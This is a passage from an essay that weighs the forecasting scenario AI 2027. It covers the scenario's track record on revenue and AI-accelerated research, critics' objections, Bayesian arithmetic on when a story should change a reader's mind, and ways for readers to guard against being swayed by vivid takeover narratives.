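| Largest AI company's yearly rate of revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last figures come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares many forecasts from the previous 18 months and ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress, and AI researchers had also been too cautious.

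The authors did most of the scoring themselves, and the result depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, got between 58 and 66 percent when it averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power. Todd's overall figure is the authors' own estimate. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an unaffiliated project, lists evidence for and against each prediction, but it also uses the authors' grades as a reference point. Still, the authors published their misses, including an error in a graph. Coding time horizons were growing at 66 percent of the pace shown in that graph, but they were slightly ahead of the trajectory the authors had meant to show.

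The scenario did better on technology and money than on politics. Its authors describe the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as very accurate and the next, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, though they now doubt they chose a good survey to measure it. This matters because the endings depend on politics, and a good revenue forecast is little evidence of how a committee would vote on Agent-4.

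In November 2026, METR, which tests AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

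The new estimate also counts against the AI 2027 team's later work. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, such an acceleration had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. Kokotajlo's own median date for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. The original scenario was closer on this point than the later, more careful model. That doesn't justify the curve titotal criticized, since a date can be roughly right for the wrong reason. But Marcus's claim that the scenario probably left out years, if not decades, now looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

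### Which step a reader attacks

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that this will soon make AI better than experts at everything. Progress in other fields may depend on data that companies cannot collect quickly, and METR's report contains no evidence about that. Marcus objected to earlier steps in the scenario, doubting that AI agents would soon become reliable and that companies could create good training data for subjects such as war and trade, where nobody can easily check the answers.

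These objections follow from the critics' views of AI, much as historians' judgments of close calls followed from their theories of world politics. That isn't a fault in itself. To test for bias, researchers could ask about a step that those views don't bear on, just as theories of world politics don't bear on the weather over Cuba. For example, they could ask readers how likely an employee of an AI company would be to leak a worrying memo to a newspaper. Opinions about language models should make little difference to the answer. If skeptics consistently thought the leak less likely than believers did, the skeptics would probably be underrating the whole story, and the believers might be overrating it.

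Neither Tetlock's experiments nor those of Tversky and Kahneman tested readers of AI scenarios, so applying their results to a work as long as a short book takes some guesswork. Added length may not persuade people further, since the nine extra what-ifs about the missile crisis had no detectable effect. Researchers could settle some of this by randomly assigning people to read *AI 2027*, a one-page summary of it, or an equally long and well-written story in which AI progress stalls. Before and after reading, everyone would estimate the chance of an AI takeover by 2035. If *AI 2027* changed estimates more than the summary did, researchers could check whether its readers had learned relevant facts or had only found the outcome easier to picture.

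### When a story should change a reader's mind

A scenario is evidence for an outcome only if someone would be less likely to produce such a scenario when the outcome is not going to happen. For a well-written story this difference is usually small. Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, and he could presumably have done the same for a story in which AI disappoints everyone. Suppose the chance that a skilled team can write a convincing story of an AI takeover is 0.95 if a takeover is coming and 0.90 if it isn't. A reader who began at 20 percent should move to

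(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.21.

*AI 2027* illustrates the problem because it has two endings that branch from the same events, one in which humans lose control and one in which they keep it.

A scenario is more useful to readers who had thought the outcome impossible because nobody could explain how it would happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 partly because few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the arrival of superintelligence. A plausible path gives these readers the explanation they lacked, but it shouldn't convince them that the outcome is likely, since many things that could happen never do.

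Failing to write a realistic scenario can be more informative than succeeding. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors spent some time trying to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it would have required more cooperation between countries than they found believable. In the slowdown ending they did publish, humanity gets lucky in several places.

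This failure is evidence that safe outcomes are hard to reach, because the authors were trying to succeed. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 0.6 if safe outcomes are hard to reach and 0.2 if they aren't. A reader who thought there was a 20 percent chance that they are hard to reach should then raise it to 43 percent. But the authors' own theories shaped what they found realistic. An experienced arms control negotiator might have filled the gap quickly, so it would mean more if several teams with different backgrounds failed at the same point. The authors offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and some critics have published their own forecasts. Lunt wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* because he thought the scenario was "way off" and wanted his disagreement on record.

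Predictions that readers can check along the way also count as evidence, provided they could have been wrong. The revenue figures for 2026 could have been, but the statement that companies train AI models to follow written guidelines was already true in April 2025, as the authors admit when they grade it. In an earlier scenario, from 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. That deserves some credit, but people noticed this scenario partly because it did well, and others from that year may have been forgotten because they did badly. The record of *AI 2027* is more informative because readers have followed it from the start.

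A correct prediction supports later steps only to the extent that they rest on the same reasoning. AI 2027 bases its sections up to the end of 2026 largely on trends in computing power and test scores, and describes its later forecasts as much less certain. Faster research in 2026 makes superhuman research in 2027 more likely, but it is much weaker evidence about the goals AI will develop, for which AI 2027 offers only a weak guess.

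The best reason to accept a step in *AI 2027* is evidence from outside the story. METR's report, for example, supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research, whatever one thinks of the OpenBrain story. Readers can check each step for such evidence. There is a good deal for some steps, such as the growth of computing power, and almost none for others, such as the committee's vote.

### Before and after reading

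A reader can guard against much of this by writing down an estimate before opening the scenario, for a question with a clear answer and date, such as whether AI systems will have taken control from humans by 2035. Without that record, it is hard to tell afterwards how much the story changed the reader's mind. If the estimate rises, the reader can list which facts or arguments were new. If there were none, the increase probably came from the way the scenario was written.

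Unpacking the alternatives as thoroughly as the catastrophe also helps. A reader might start with 10 percent for an AI takeover and 90 percent for humans staying in control. After reading about three ways AI could take over, the reader gives each 10 percent. The total is now 120 percent, and scaling it down to 100 would make a takeover 25 percent likely. The reader then considers three ways humans could stay in control: progress stalls, safety methods work, or governments slow development. If each of these gets 40 percent, the total rises to 150 percent, and scaling it down to 100 would make a takeover 20 percent likely.

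That is still twice the original estimate, perhaps because two lists of equal length pull the reader towards an even split. Scaling can leave some of the inflation, as it did for the imaginary expert on Canada, so it helps to return to the written estimate and ask what has changed since. Readers have a reason to raise the 10 percent if they learned from METR's report that AI is already speeding up its own development, but probably not if they mainly remember the leaked memo and the 6–4 vote.
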